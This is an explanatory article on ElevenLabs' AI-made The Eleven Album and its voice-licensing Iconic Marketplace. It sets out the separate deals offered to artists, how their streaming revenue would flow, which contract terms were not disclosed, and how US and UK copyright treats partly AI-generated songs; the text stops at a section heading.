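# The Eleven Album and ElevenLabs' Iconic Marketplace: what artists were offered, on what terms

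## The album, the company and the separate offers to artists

*The Eleven Album* is a collection of songs that the AI audio company ElevenLabs released on 21 January 2026. Thirteen acts, including Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel, made the tracks with Eleven Music, the company's AI model for generating songs from text prompts. In the same announcement, ElevenLabs promoted its Iconic Marketplace, a catalogue through which well-known people, or their estates, license their voices. The album and the marketplace are separate deals, though the shared announcement makes them easy to confuse. ElevenLabs also has two other arrangements with musicians, one for their existing songs and one for songs they generate. The four arrangements involve different rights and different payers, so an artist has to know which one is being offered before judging its terms.

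### The company and its song generator

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski founded ElevenLabs in 2022 and launched it publicly in January 2023. Its original business is synthetic speech. Customers type text, and the software reads it aloud in a stock voice or a copy of a particular person's voice. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals*, the company was still best known for voiceovers and voice agents (programs that hold spoken conversations, for instance with a firm's customers) when it moved into music in August 2025. Its new rivals Suno and Udio were already defending lawsuits from major record labels over the music they had used for training.

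ElevenLabs (2025) said at the launch that Eleven Music turns a written description of a genre, mood or theme into a full song within minutes, with or without vocals and in a choice of many languages. The user can then change the lyrics, timing or instruments of one section without altering the rest. They can also download up to six stems, each containing the audio of one part of the arrangement, such as the drums or the vocal. A producer can load a stem into ordinary studio software and mix it with human playing or singing. Emily Falvey, a Nashville songwriter on the album, did something similar when she generated a tropical house track with the model and wrote her song over it.

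Eleven Music's rules don't allow the public to order a new song in a star's voice. The terms that Music Business Worldwide read in August 2025 barred users from typing the name of any artist or songwriter, living or dead, as well as song titles, album titles and the names of labels and publishers. They also barred prompts for output that mimics a recording artist's voice in a misleading way. ElevenLabs offers famous voices as a separate product, under a different permission.

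### The thirteen acts

In its press release ElevenLabs (2026) named these contributors:

- Liza Minnelli, singer and actress, winner of an Emmy, a Grammy, an Oscar and a Tony
- Art Garfunkel, singer, winner of eight Grammys
- Michael Feinstein, singer and pianist, nominated for five Grammys
- Patrick Patrikios, producer and songwriter with credits for Britney Spears and Christina Aguilera
- King Willonius, comedian and songwriter, known for the viral AI song "BBL Drizzy"
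- IAMSU!, rapper and producer from the San Francisco Bay Area
- Demitri Leiros, composer for film and television
- Emily Falvey, singer and songwriter
- Sunsetto, singer, songwriter and producer
- KondZilla, Brazilian funk producer with about 40 billion YouTube views
- Chris Lyons, producer and DJ, and a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz
- Kai, a virtual DJ drawn in anime style
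- Angelbaby, a virtual act with more than 400,000 monthly listeners on Spotify

Minnelli, Garfunkel and Feinstein got most of the attention, but most of the people on the list are working songwriters and producers, whose position is much closer to that of an artist likely to be considering such an offer. Lyons's firm is an investor in ElevenLabs, and it substantially increased its stake the month after the album came out, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*, so his participation is weak evidence of how an outsider would judge the terms. ElevenLabs names no human performer for Kai or Angelbaby. The album's web page, ElevenLabs' *Meet the Eleven Album*, pairs the KondZilla credit with a partner director at KondZilla who leads its branded content and AI work.

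The published streaming figures also vary. ElevenLabs credited the participants with more than 5 billion streams between them, while Staniszewski, quoted in the same press release, put the total at more than 1 billion. The album page credits Patrikios alone with more than 5 billion.

The January release had thirteen acts, though some lists differ. By June 2026 the album page showed twenty, because ElevenLabs had added the seven from a second volume. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore included the rapper Denzel Curry, whom ElevenLabs lists for neither volume.

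The Eleven Album looks more like thirteen separate releases under a shared title than a record a label would put out. Consequence's *Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel Lend Their Voices to New AI Album* described it as an exclusive Spotify release. But Creative Collaboration's *An AI Liza Minnelli is the star of the 'Eleven Album'* (2026) reported that many of the songs were in a public Spotify playlist and others, including Minnelli's, were on the ElevenLabs website. The playlist fits better with ElevenLabs' statement that the artists released their tracks through their own streaming channels.

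### Songs, recordings and voices

The law treats a song and a voice as different kinds of property, and a recorded song has two copyrights. One covers the composition (the words and music), which songwriters usually license through a publisher. The other covers the sound recording, which is one performance of that composition. The recording often belongs to a record label, although an independent artist may own it.

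Garfunkel's best-known performance is "Bridge over Troubled Water", which Paul Simon wrote and Garfunkel sang for Columbia Records. Simon's side has the right to license the composition, and the label ordinarily has the right to license the recording. If an AI company wanted to train a model on that track, Garfunkel's agreement alone would not be enough, and might not be necessary.

Copyright does not protect a voice in itself, but a performer has a right of publicity, which is a legal right to control the commercial use of one's name, likeness and, in many places, voice. In the United States this right comes mostly from state law, so its reach varies from state to state, as does whether an estate inherits it. If an advertiser generated a new sentence in a copy of Garfunkel's voice, Garfunkel could have a claim even if the advertiser copied no composition or recording. When selling its own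 service, ElevenLabs warns customers in *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* that unlicensed celebrity voice tools create legal risk under these laws.

A rights holder is whoever can grant a licence. Depending on what is being licensed, that may be the artist, an estate, a publisher or a label, and a single famous track may have several rights holders.

A voice clone is an AI model of a particular person's voice, built from recordings of them speaking or singing, that can produce words they never recorded. The album apparently includes both cloned voices and real vocals over generated backing. Minnelli's dance track, "Kids, Wait Till You Hear This", uses her actual voice, according to her representative, whose statement appears in eWeek's *Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel Join Artists Co-Creating Songs With ElevenLabs AI Tech* (2026). BroadwayWorld's *Liza Minnelli Partners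 with ElevenLabs on New AI Music Project* (2026) likewise described authentic vocals with generated arrangements. Consequence, relaying a report in the trade magazine Billboard, wrote that some other tracks were entirely AI-generated and sometimes used soundalikes of famous participants who had agreed to it.

So the headline about "an AI Liza Minnelli" was wrong about her track, and Il Sole 24 Ore called the whole project a "clone album", which fits only part of it.

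### Four offers

| Offer | What the artist hands over | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Making a track for the album | A new song made with Eleven Music, plus the publicity value of the artist's name | Streaming services, through the artist's own channels; ElevenLabs announced no fee |
| Licensing a voice through the Iconic Marketplace | Permission to generate new speech in a clone of the voice, project by project | The company or creator who requests the voice |
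| Licensing existing songs for AI training | Permission to train a model on songs already written or recorded | ElevenLabs, by way of the publisher or distributor |
| Selling or streaming tracks made with Eleven Music | A finished track that other people may play, use or remix | Buyers and subscribers, with ElevenLabs passing on a share |

ElevenLabs chose the acts for the album. It told the press, and possibly the acts themselves, that they would keep ownership of their work and all the streaming revenue. That arrangement does not require an artist to license a voice for other people's projects.

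ElevenLabs opened the Iconic Marketplace on 11 November 2025, ten weeks before the album's release, with Minnelli and Garfunkel already among the voices on offer, according to *Announcing Partnership with Sir Michael Caine to Newly Launched Iconic Marketplace*. In January, the company's press release said that several of the album's artists were about to join the marketplace, but *Introducing The Eleven Album* said they were already there. On 24 November 2026, the catalogue included Garfunkel and Feinstein. Minnelli was no longer listed, and none of the other ten acts were there. Ten months after the album's release, most of its artists were therefore not visibly using the "new revenue stream" that ElevenLabs had advertised alongside it.

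The January press release offered artists a way to license their "voice, style, or musical identity", but the marketplace sells text to speech, meaning spoken words for advertisements, narration, games and similar uses. A singer's listing there won't necessarily lead to new songs.

People who are not famous have a more open route, the Voice Library, where users share clones of their own voices and earn money when subscribers use them. ElevenLabs said in November 2025 that the library had more than 10,000 voices and that it had paid their creators over $11 million in total. It repeated the $11 million figure in March 2026, when it opened a shop for generated music, and again in April, when it launched a streaming app. The figure covers payments for voices in the library, so it does not indicate what a song will earn or what a celebrity can charge for a licence.

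**Training licences** cover an artist's back catalogue, and the artist may never deal with ElevenLabs directly. The company has made agreements with the publisher Kobalt; with Merlin, which negotiates digital licences for independent labels and distributors; and later with the distributor Believe. A songwriter could take part in such a deal without using Eleven Music, and Falvey could make her album track without licensing any older songs.

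ElevenLabs' September 2026 agreement with Universal Music Group is harder to classify. Universal Music Group (2026) described a licensing deal and a new platform on which fans will remix and reinterpret tracks from participating artists. Like a training licence, the platform uses existing songs, but ElevenLabs also lists "personalized vocal experiences" among the planned features, which might use the performer's voice. An artist on a Universal label would want to know whether one consent is meant to cover both the songs and the voice.

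**Selling generated tracks** requires no reputation, and there are two outlets for it. On one of them, the Music Marketplace, users publish songs they have made with Eleven Music, and other customers buy licences to use them in videos, advertisements, games or live events. Patrikios was one of the first sellers, according to ElevenLabs' *Introducing the Music Marketplace in ElevenCreative*. The marketplace is more like a stock music library than a record shop, because ElevenLabs forbids buyers to put the tracks on Spotify, Apple Music or similar services.

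ElevenMusic, the second outlet, is a consumer app and website where people stream, remix and generate songs. Royalties there depend on listener engagement and the platform's revenue, but ElevenLabs had not disclosed the payout structure when PYMNTS published *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up*.

The product names are easy to confuse. Eleven Music, with a space, is the model, and ElevenMusic, without one, is the app. Even Music Business Worldwide, which follows the company closely, wrote in April 2026 that ElevenLabs had first announced "ElevenMusic" about eight months earlier, but that announcement was for the model. The word "marketplace" is even more confusing. ElevenLabs has an Iconic Marketplace and a Music Marketplace, and it sometimes calls its Voice Library the Voice Marketplace. Murphy (2026), in *Building the interaction layer for AI*, also introduced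 an "ElevenLabs Marketplace" for business customers. A manager who gets an email about "the marketplace" may need to ask which one.

### Chronology

ElevenLabs added these offers one at a time. When the album came out, the voice catalogue was already open, but neither outlet for selling generated music existed yet.

- **5 August 2025:** ElevenLabs launches Eleven Music and announces its agreements with Kobalt and Merlin.
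- **11 November 2025:** ElevenLabs opens the Iconic Marketplace with Michael Caine and more than 25 other voices.
- **21 January 2026:** ElevenLabs releases *The Eleven Album*.
- **February 2026:** ElevenLabs raises $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion, as Publishers Weekly reported.
- **19 March 2026:** ElevenLabs opens the Music Marketplace, on the date given by AI Musicpreneur (2026).
- **1 April 2026:** The ElevenMusic app arrives on Apple's App Store.
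- **30 April 2026:** Believe confirms its licensing agreement, in the week of ElevenMusic's wider launch and of *Eleven Album Vol. 2*, which has eight tracks.
- **10 September 2026:** Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs announce their agreement, ElevenLabs' first with a major label.
- **28 September 2026:** ElevenLabs releases Eleven v4, a speech model for which Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, promise more authentic voice cloning.

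## What the album's artists were promised

ElevenLabs has not published a contract for *The Eleven Album*. Most public information about the terms comes from one sentence in the January press release, where ElevenLabs said that the artists keep full ownership of their work and that, because they used "their own streaming channels" for the release, "all streaming revenue" belongs to them.

Several news outlets repeated this, but they were relaying the company's account. BitcoinEthereumNews' *ElevenLabs Just Dropped An AI Music Album Featuring Grammy Legends*, a copy of a Forbes article, put the artists' share at 100% of "any streaming revenue" and attributed the promise to ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs left the sentence out of its own launch post, and the closest statement there is a quote from Minnelli about artists' ownership. The omission may not be significant, but a lawyer who wants to hold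 the company to the promise should keep a copy of the press release.

ElevenLabs presented ownership, self-release and revenue as three benefits, but the third follows from the other two, because an artist who owns a recording and uploads it personally will collect the streaming money anyway. That money doesn't come from ElevenLabs, which promised only to take none of it.

The album's artists apparently got the same basic promise of ownership as ordinary subscribers. NBC News' *Liza Minnelli is among the artists who collaborated* quotes Sophia Noel, who works on partnerships at ElevenLabs, as saying that any user who creates music with the company's tools owns it "entirely". The standard customer contract may add conditions to that promise.

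It is still a better starting point than many record contracts, under which the label owns the recording or controls it for years. Minnelli made that comparison when she recalled her parents making "wonderful dreams that were owned by other people". Ownership also covers more than streaming. If the artists hold what ElevenLabs called "full authorship and commercial rights", Demitri Leiros could license his instrumental to a film, and Minnelli could sell downloads of her song, as she did. All this assumes that the law lets someone own a partly generated track.

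### From the listener to the artist

A streaming service pools the money from subscribers and advertisers, keeps roughly a third, and divides the rest among rights holders according to their share of all plays, so there is no set price per play. Each song has two copyrights, and the payment is split between them. The larger part goes to whoever controls the sound recording. The smaller part pays for the composition and reaches the songwriter through publishers and collecting societies, which are organisations that license songs for many writers at once.

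Most artists can't upload directly to Spotify, so they use a distributor, such as TuneCore, which delivers their tracks to streaming services and collects the money the recordings earn. Some distributors charge a yearly fee, while others keep a percentage. If an artist has a record contract, the label collects the money and pays the artist a royalty, often only after the label has earned back its advance and costs.

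"All streaming revenue" most naturally means that ElevenLabs takes nothing from what is left after the streaming service keeps its share of listeners' payments and the distributor deducts any fee. ElevenLabs did not mention composition royalties, which matter a great deal to a writer like Emily Falvey. A distributor's payment usually covers only the recording, so she would normally have to register her song separately to collect those royalties.

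The term "the artists" is just as vague. Feinstein said he made his track with his music partner Bobby Day, who isn't one of the thirteen named acts. For Kai and Angelbaby, the money presumably goes to whoever runs the virtual act. ElevenLabs' promise doesn't specify how collaborators divide the income, so they would need their own written agreement.

The phrase "their own streaming channels" could mean the artist's profile page or the distributor account behind it. Several companies can deliver recordings to the same profile, so a new song might appear beside Garfunkel's old ones while the money goes to an account he doesn't control. The press release suggests that each artist used their own account, but a manager should ask who delivers the track and who receives the payment. An artist under an exclusive recording contract would probably also need the label's consent, and the label might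 want its usual share.

The choice of distributor has mattered more since January. Music Business Worldwide reported that when Believe confirmed its licence with ElevenLabs in April, it also announced that it and its subsidiary TuneCore would block AI-generated tracks from unlicensed platforms. Tracks made with Eleven Music should therefore not be blocked. But an artist who relies on either distributor now has an interest in that licence staying in force, even if ElevenLabs takes no share of the income.

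### What a million streams would pay

Streaming services don't set a price per play, so any per-stream figure is an average calculated afterwards. This example assumes that the recording side receives $4 per thousand plays, a round number that neither ElevenLabs nor Spotify has quoted as a rate. The percentages in the table are also assumptions. One million plays would bring in $4,000, and the artist's share would depend on who else has a claim to the money.

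| Arrangement | Deduction from $4,000 | Artist receives |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor charging a yearly fee | The fee | $4,000 less the fee |
| Distributor keeping 10% | $400 | $3,600 |
| Same distributor, with income split equally between two collaborators | $400, then half the remainder | $1,800 |
| Label paying a 20% royalty | $3,200 | $800, once the label has recovered its costs |

Not counting composition royalties, which would be extra, an artist who owns the recording and pays a distributor 10% would get four and a half times as much per play as an artist on the assumed label royalty. The label's artist may also have had an advance and a marketing budget, but ElevenLabs announced neither for the album.

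ElevenLabs gave up very little by taking no share. If it had kept half of the $3,600, as a label with an even split would, it would have earned $1,800 per million plays, or $23,400 if each of the thirteen acts had reached a million. At that rate, the album would have needed about 2.8 billion plays to earn ElevenLabs 1% of the $500 million it raised in February. By the company's own higher estimate, the thirteen acts had a little over 5 billion streams combined from all their previous work.

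Even at $8 per thousand plays, the company would still have needed about 1.4 billion plays. The promise to leave all the streaming money to the artists was real, but it cost ElevenLabs almost nothing, and any marketing value from the release could easily outweigh that cost.

The $3,600 from a million plays is worth having, but that is a lot of plays for a song made as an experiment. At 50,000 plays, the artist would earn $180. A working songwriter should probably judge the offer without counting on streaming income.

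### Where people could hear the songs

At launch, ElevenLabs sent listeners to its own website or to Spotify. Consequence reported an exclusive Spotify deal, which would have limited "all streaming revenue" to revenue from one service.

The artists' own announcements make an exclusive deal unlikely. *The Eleven Album* (2026), a post on Art Garfunkel's official website dated 21 January, described the album as available on "major streaming platforms". Two days later, Minnelli announced in a release carried by EIN Presswire (2026) that her song was on all the major platforms and on sale through digital retailers. If Spotify had any exclusive right to her track, it ended within two days.

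Reports also differ on the number of songs. McQuarrie (2026), in *Renowned Artists Collaborated on The Eleven Album by ElevenLabs*, counted eight on 22 January, and The Daily Beast's *Music Legend, 79, Ends 13-Year Hiatus With AI Song* counted 11, although ElevenLabs had announced tracks from thirteen acts. The counts probably differ because the songs reached the streaming services at different times. Minnelli's was one of the late ones, and an ElevenLabs spokesperson told Mashable, in a report that Creative Collaboration reproduced, that all of the songs would be on Spotify "soon".

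The songs did not all appear together, which supports the claim that the artists released them through their own channels. A single distributor would normally have released a finished album all at once, but with thirteen acts making their own arrangements, some songs will be late.

A Spotify playlist links to tracks that other people have uploaded, and a play from the playlist earns the rights holder the same as any other play. ElevenLabs could choose the songs and their order without handling any of the money.

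ElevenLabs did not say that it would pay for plays on its own website. Minnelli's name was in many of the headlines, and readers who wanted to hear her song on launch day may have had to go to a page where ElevenLabs was promoting its song generator. Those plays may have earned her nothing. Any lost income was probably small, since 100,000 plays would be worth $400 at the rate assumed above. An artist could avoid the problem by asking ElevenLabs to wait until the distributor has delivered the song and then link to the streaming services.

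### Fees, equity and other missing terms

ElevenLabs did not say whether it paid the artists a fee or an advance, and neither Forbes nor NBC News reported one. The artists may still have received one, because companies and performers often keep such payments confidential.

The filmmaker Justine Bateman, a prominent critic of generative AI, told Mashable that nobody legitimate in the business partners with technology companies for free. She assumed that such companies pay well for the publicity, which is a reasonable guess, but she didn't claim any knowledge of these contracts. Some participants also had other reasons to say yes. Minnelli's song shares its title with the memoir she wrote with Feinstein and published in March, so the release promoted their book as well as ElevenLabs' software. Chris Lyons's firm had invested in ElevenLabs.

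Minnelli has said more about payment than anyone else involved. In her January statement, she said her team had hired musicians and arrangers as consultants, including a musician with Parkinson's disease who finds it hard to play but can still guide the sound. Working without a big record label had let everyone take part on equal terms, she said, adding, "Everyone is getting paid and receives equity."

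She didn't say who was paying or what the equity was in. She probably meant a share in the song or its income, since she was talking about the people who worked on it and contrasting the arrangement with a label's. She could also have meant shares in ElevenLabs, which some performers own. Sacra, which researches private companies, lists Jamie Foxx, Eva Longoria and Matthew McConaughey among ElevenLabs' investors.

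The difference could be worth more than the streaming income. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs’s $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno’s* reports that ElevenLabs let employees sell shares at a valuation of $6.6 billion in autumn 2025, and that investors valued it at $11 billion in February. If a hypothetical grant worth $10,000 in the autumn rose in step with the valuation, it would have gained roughly $6,700 on paper by February, compared with the $3,600 from a million streams. Turning the grant into cash might take years, though. In November 2026, Staniszewski called 2028 a good goal for starting preparations for a stock exchange listing, but he didn't commit to a date for the listing itself.

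Minnelli also said she would not allow ElevenLabs to "create, clone or copy my voice", in a Facebook statement that The Daily Beast quoted. She may have been talking only about the song, because ElevenLabs had already announced her as one of the voices on its Iconic Marketplace. Either way, her statement suggests that an artist with enough standing can set their own conditions, and that the thirteen acts may have had different contracts.

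| Term | What ElevenLabs or an artist has disclosed | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The artists keep it, according to ElevenLabs | The contract wording, and any licence that the artists granted to ElevenLabs |
| Streaming revenue | All of it goes to the artists | Whether plays on ElevenLabs' website earn anything |
| Fee or advance | Minnelli said that everyone on her track was "getting paid" | Who paid, how much, and whether the other acts received a fee |
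| Equity | Minnelli said that everyone "receives equity" | What the equity is in, and whether the other acts have any |
| Length of term | Nothing | Whether and when ElevenLabs' rights end |
| Promotional rights | ElevenLabs uses the artists' names, pictures and tracks on its album page | How long it may do so, in which advertisements, and with whose approval |
| Exclusivity | Minnelli's song is on all major platforms | Whether the artists may work with rivals such as Suno |
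| Use of sessions for training | Minnelli ruled out cloning her voice | Whether ElevenLabs may train its models on the artists' prompts, vocals and edits |

The most important gap concerns licences, because a licence can take away much of what "full ownership" seems to give. An artist can own a track outright and still have granted ElevenLabs a permanent, free right to use it in advertising. The press release would be accurate whether or not the artists granted such a licence. *ElevenLabs made an AI album to plug its music generator* (Weatherbed, 2026) treated the release as promotion. If that was its purpose, the right to keep using famous names was worth more to the company than a share of the royalties. In June 2026 those names were still on the ElevenLabs album page, directly above a sales pitch for Eleven Music.

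Training raises the same problem. A singer who uploads clean vocals, tries several versions and rejects most of them produces material useful to an AI developer. Noel told NBC News that the company had trained its music model entirely on licensed music. That assurance wouldn't protect the singer's sessions, because the album contract could itself license them for training. An artist who objects should ask for a clause that specifically excludes the sessions from training, including unreleased takes.

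Anyone who gets an offer now may see different terms. ElevenLabs made *Eleven Album Vol. 2* for its ElevenMusic app, where users can remix the songs. The executive producer, Roahn Hylton, said that the platform's design would "keep ownership with artists and writers", and Kevin Jonas Sr., who manages the Danger Twins, also spoke of artists keeping their rights. In the comments that Music Business Worldwide published, neither repeated the January promise about streaming revenue. That promise would be harder to keep in the app, because ElevenLabs is the streaming service there and decides how much of the platform's income to pay out.

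## How the tracks were made and what "full ownership" covers

US copyright protects only what people create, so the value of owning a track on *The Eleven Album* depends on how much of it a person wrote or performed. ElevenLabs published no song-by-song breakdown. In its launch post, it said only that some artists used the model to generate music to write over, while others used it to try a new genre or speed up production. The artists and the press provided some of the missing details.

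### Who did what

On "Kids, Wait Till You Hear This", Liza Minnelli speaks rather than sings, and the model supplied the arrangement. According to eWeek, she repeats the title and the phrase "All eyes on you" over an electronic dance track, and finishes with "All eyes on me".

Mashable's headline, which Creative Collaboration reproduced, gave a different impression by making "an AI Liza Minnelli" the star of the album. Minnelli answered her critics on Facebook on 22 January, the day after the release. "We used AI arrangements. Not AI vocals," she wrote, adding that "the shout outs are all mine!" (quoted in The Independent's *Liza Minnelli clarifies how much AI was used in her new song*). The mistake was easy to make because ElevenLabs is best known for cloning voices and had announced Minnelli's as one of those it licenses.

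Her correction covers only the voice. She didn't say who prompted the model, or whether the musicians and arrangers her team hired changed what it produced. Mashable's reviewer couldn't tell how much she contributed to the production.

Art Garfunkel's track, "Authorship", is a spoken excerpt from his memoir *What Is It All But Luminous* over AI-generated piano and the sound of rain. He described the method as "my voice plus the technology". He probably read the passage himself, but his description would also fit a reading by the licensed clone of his voice that ElevenLabs already had. At launch, Consequence found it unclear whether his and Minnelli's vocals were human, and only Minnelli is known to have clarified this.

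Emily Falvey wrote over her generated tropical house track much as many pop songwriters write over a producer's backing track. She didn't say who sings on the finished recording.

KondZilla experimented with elements of Brazilian funk and ended up with a trap and R&B track in English. Mashable called it "She got that fire" and found it derivative. KondZilla said he would like to make a full Brazilian funk track "as the technology evolves", which suggests that the model couldn't yet make funk to his satisfaction. He didn't say who wrote the English words.

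Michael Feinstein, who made a dance track with Bobby Day, emphasized direction and choice. "AI may offer infinite options," he said. "Creators have to make the final choices."

Consequence repeated Billboard's report that the album included wholly generated tracks and authorised soundalikes, but didn't say which songs those were. The virtual acts Kai and Angelbaby are the obvious candidates, but that is a guess. Listening may not identify the songs either, since Mashable's reviewer thought nobody who heard Demitri Leiros's instrumental in a film would suspect AI.

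### The human authorship rule

In the leading US case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture made by a system he built, the Creativity Machine, naming the machine as author. The US Copyright Office refused. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That left the ruling in place, but the justices can still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

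Thaler had said that the machine made the picture on its own, so the judges didn't have to decide how much human work is enough for copyright. But even a wholly generated song usually starts with somebody typing a prompt. The main guide to these mixed cases is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It explains how the Office decides what to register, but it doesn't bind the courts.

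The Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone don't make the user an author. It compared them to a client's instructions to a hired artist. The client supplies ideas, which copyright doesn't cover, and the artist turns them into a particular picture or tune. To illustrate this, the Office gave Google's Gemini a long, detailed prompt for a cat in glasses reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt left the cat's colouring and pose to Gemini, which also gave the cat a human hand. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

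Written prompts leave at least as much undecided in music. The song generator Udio tells users that the same text describes "an infinite number of possible" tracks. Universal Music Group argued to the Office that someone who prompts for a song is no more its author than someone who asks a musician friend to write one.

Revising a prompt many times doesn't earn copyright in the result. The Office treats each revision as another roll of the dice, and picking the best result as accepting the machine's work. So if the "final choices" Feinstein described were only choices between finished versions, they would not qualify for copyright. He or Day would need to have contributed something to the music itself.

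A person can do that by giving the model a drawing, lyric or recording that remains recognisable in the result. The Office registered one artist's picture on this basis, but only for the parts of her hand-drawn sketch that were still visible in the AI-rendered version. A person can also change the output creatively, or select and arrange many pieces of it. For a comic book with AI images, the Office accepted the human text and the layout but excluded the images.

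Eleven Music lets users rework one section of a song at a time. Midjourney, an image generator, has a similar tool for regenerating part of a picture. The Office said such tools can give users enough control, depending on how they use them, so a producer who rebuilt a song section by section would have a better claim than one who generated fifty versions and kept the best.

A pending case may change the rule on prompts. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts in Midjourney to make an image that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he argues that using AI is no different from using a camera and relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court accepted a photographer as an author. That comparison is difficult for Allen because the photographer posed the sitter and arranged the costume himself, whereas Midjourney turned Allen's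 words into an image.

Allen and the Office have each asked a federal court in Colorado to decide the case without a trial. The case was still pending on 7 July, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). In October, Mills (2026) still gave human authorship as the US rule in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, and said that prompts alone don't satisfy it. The Colorado court may have ruled since, which is worth checking before signing a contract. A win for Allen would mostly help people whose tracks came from heavy prompting, and it wouldn't bind courts elsewhere.

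### Three kinds of track

This table applies the Office's approach to the album. It assumes that nobody rewrote or rearranged the generated parts.

| How the artist made the track | Protected in the composition | Protected in the sound recording | What a stranger could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke or sang over a generated backing | Any substantial words or melody that a person wrote | The human vocal | The backing without the vocal |
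| Wrote lyrics and a melody over a generated track | The lyrics and melody | The vocal, if a person performed it | The backing without the song |
| Generated everything from prompts | Nothing | Nothing | The whole track |

Minnelli's track has a human vocal over a generated backing. Copyright covers the recording of her voice, so anyone who uploads the finished song without permission is infringing. Her words, "All eyes on you", offer much less protection, because US copyright doesn't cover titles or short phrases.

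If the model generated the entire backing, a rival could isolate it with software, hire someone else to speak the same lines and release the result. Copyright in a recording covers only the recorded sounds, so it doesn't stop anyone from making a similar recording from scratch. Minnelli might still have a right-of-publicity claim if the new performer imitated her.

She probably couldn't claim the pairing of voice and backing as a creative arrangement. The Office generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements, and when Congress passed the Copyright Act, it gave a song made up of words and music as an example of too few. But if a musician her team hired played or rewrote a part that is audible in the final mix, that part has a human author. Advice on what to type wouldn't make the musician an author.

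Garfunkel's position is stronger because his words come from a book. Copyright protects the passage whoever reads it aloud, so someone copying the track could freely use only the piano and rain. If his voice clone did the reading, copyright would still protect the text but might not protect the recording of the voice.

Falvey wrote the lyrics and melody over a generated track, and these are the parts of a song that songwriters normally sell. Another singer who wants to release a cover needs a licence for Falvey's lyrics and melody, however the backing was made. If Falvey sang on the recording, copyright protects her performance too. If the model generated the vocal, its sound has no human author, but anyone who copied it would also be copying her lyrics and melody.

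Falvey has no such control over the music underneath. Another songwriter could write a different song over the same tropical house track, and she would have no copyright claim.

She could reduce that risk by hiring musicians to record a new backing. According to the Office, using AI to find ideas doesn't affect the copyright in a work that doesn't include the AI's output. If the musicians reproduced the generated parts note for note, she would have a protectable recording, but others would still be free to use the notes. For a songwriter who expects substantial income from a track, a new arrangement may be worth the studio time.

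KondZilla's track could fit any row of the table. Bringing the feel of Brazilian funk into trap is a matter of style, which copyright doesn't protect. His claim depends on whether he or a colleague wrote words, a tune or a beat used in the song.

If a track were wholly generated, a stranger could download it, retitle it and sell it, and the act behind it would have no copyright claim. The exception would be any lyrics the user wrote and pasted into the model, because they would still be recognisable in the result.

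A singer's consent to a soundalike vocal doesn't change this, because consent deals with the singer's right of publicity and doesn't make anybody the author of a generated performance. If a company took the track and used the famous voice in an advertisement, the singer might still be able to sue under that right, even though nobody owned the song.

### A promise from ElevenLabs is not a copyright

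ElevenLabs said that the artists would keep "full ownership" and "full authorship". The company can agree by contract not to claim a track or a share of its income, and an artist could sue if it broke that agreement. Ownership rights against anyone else come from copyright, because a contract with ElevenLabs doesn't bind a stranger who copies the song. Authorship depends on what the artist did, so ElevenLabs can't grant it.

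The Decoder's *Elevenlabs now lets you sell AI music you don't own* made a similar point about ElevenLabs' shop for generated music, which opened in March, and added that the company's terms don't rule out another user getting a near-identical track. The headline is fair for music made from prompts alone, but it goes too far for a song like Falvey's, where a person wrote the part most listeners will remember.

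The difference is likely to come up when an artist tries to sell rights. Suppose a film studio wants exclusive use of Leiros's instrumental. Its lawyers will probably ask him to guarantee that he owns the copyright. He can guarantee this for the themes if he composed them and used Eleven Music only to produce them. But if he typed a description and accepted the result, he can't safely give the guarantee, because he has no right to stop others from using the music. An instrumental also has no lyrics or vocal in which he could claim copyright instead.

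ElevenLabs' guarantee wouldn't solve his problem unless the company also agreed to cover his losses if the guarantee proved false. The company announced no such commitment for the album.

In practice an artist may have more protection than this suggests, because a copyist can't easily tell which parts of a track a person made and could be sued for guessing wrong. That risk might deter a company with lawyers, but probably not an anonymous uploader.

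To sue over a US work, an artist generally has to register it first. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to describe what the human author contributed. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works this way, with each registration covering only the human part. The Office turned Allen down after he refused to exclude what Midjourney had generated, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*.

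An artist working with Eleven Music should therefore keep lyric drafts, raw vocal takes and a record of edits. A manager negotiating a deal like the album's could also ask for a written list of what the model generated and what people added, ideally made while those involved still remember the details.

### The UK

A song generated entirely by AI may have an owner in the UK. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives 50 years of protection to a computer-generated musical work with no human author, and treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary" to create it as its author. Copyright in a sound recording goes to its producer, meaning whoever arranged for its making, and doesn't require a human performer. But when the Intellectual Property Office reviewed the rule on computer-generated works in 2022, it found no case that applied it to AI. The government began another consultation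 in December 2024, so the law may have changed since.

It is also unclear whether the artist who wrote the prompt or ElevenLabs, which built and runs the model, "made the arrangements" for a song from Eleven Music. If a court chose ElevenLabs, the company would own the copyright, and the artist would need a signed document transferring it, not just a sentence in a press release.

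## Licensing a voice through the Iconic Marketplace

The doubts about who owns a generated song matter less when an artist licenses a voice, because the license depends mainly on the right of publicity, not on copyright. On the Iconic Marketplace, the artist or another rights holder considers each project and can refuse it. ElevenLabs has published that rule but not a price or a sample contract, so the terms depend largely on what the rights holder negotiates, first with ElevenLabs and then with each buyer.

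### Joining the catalogue

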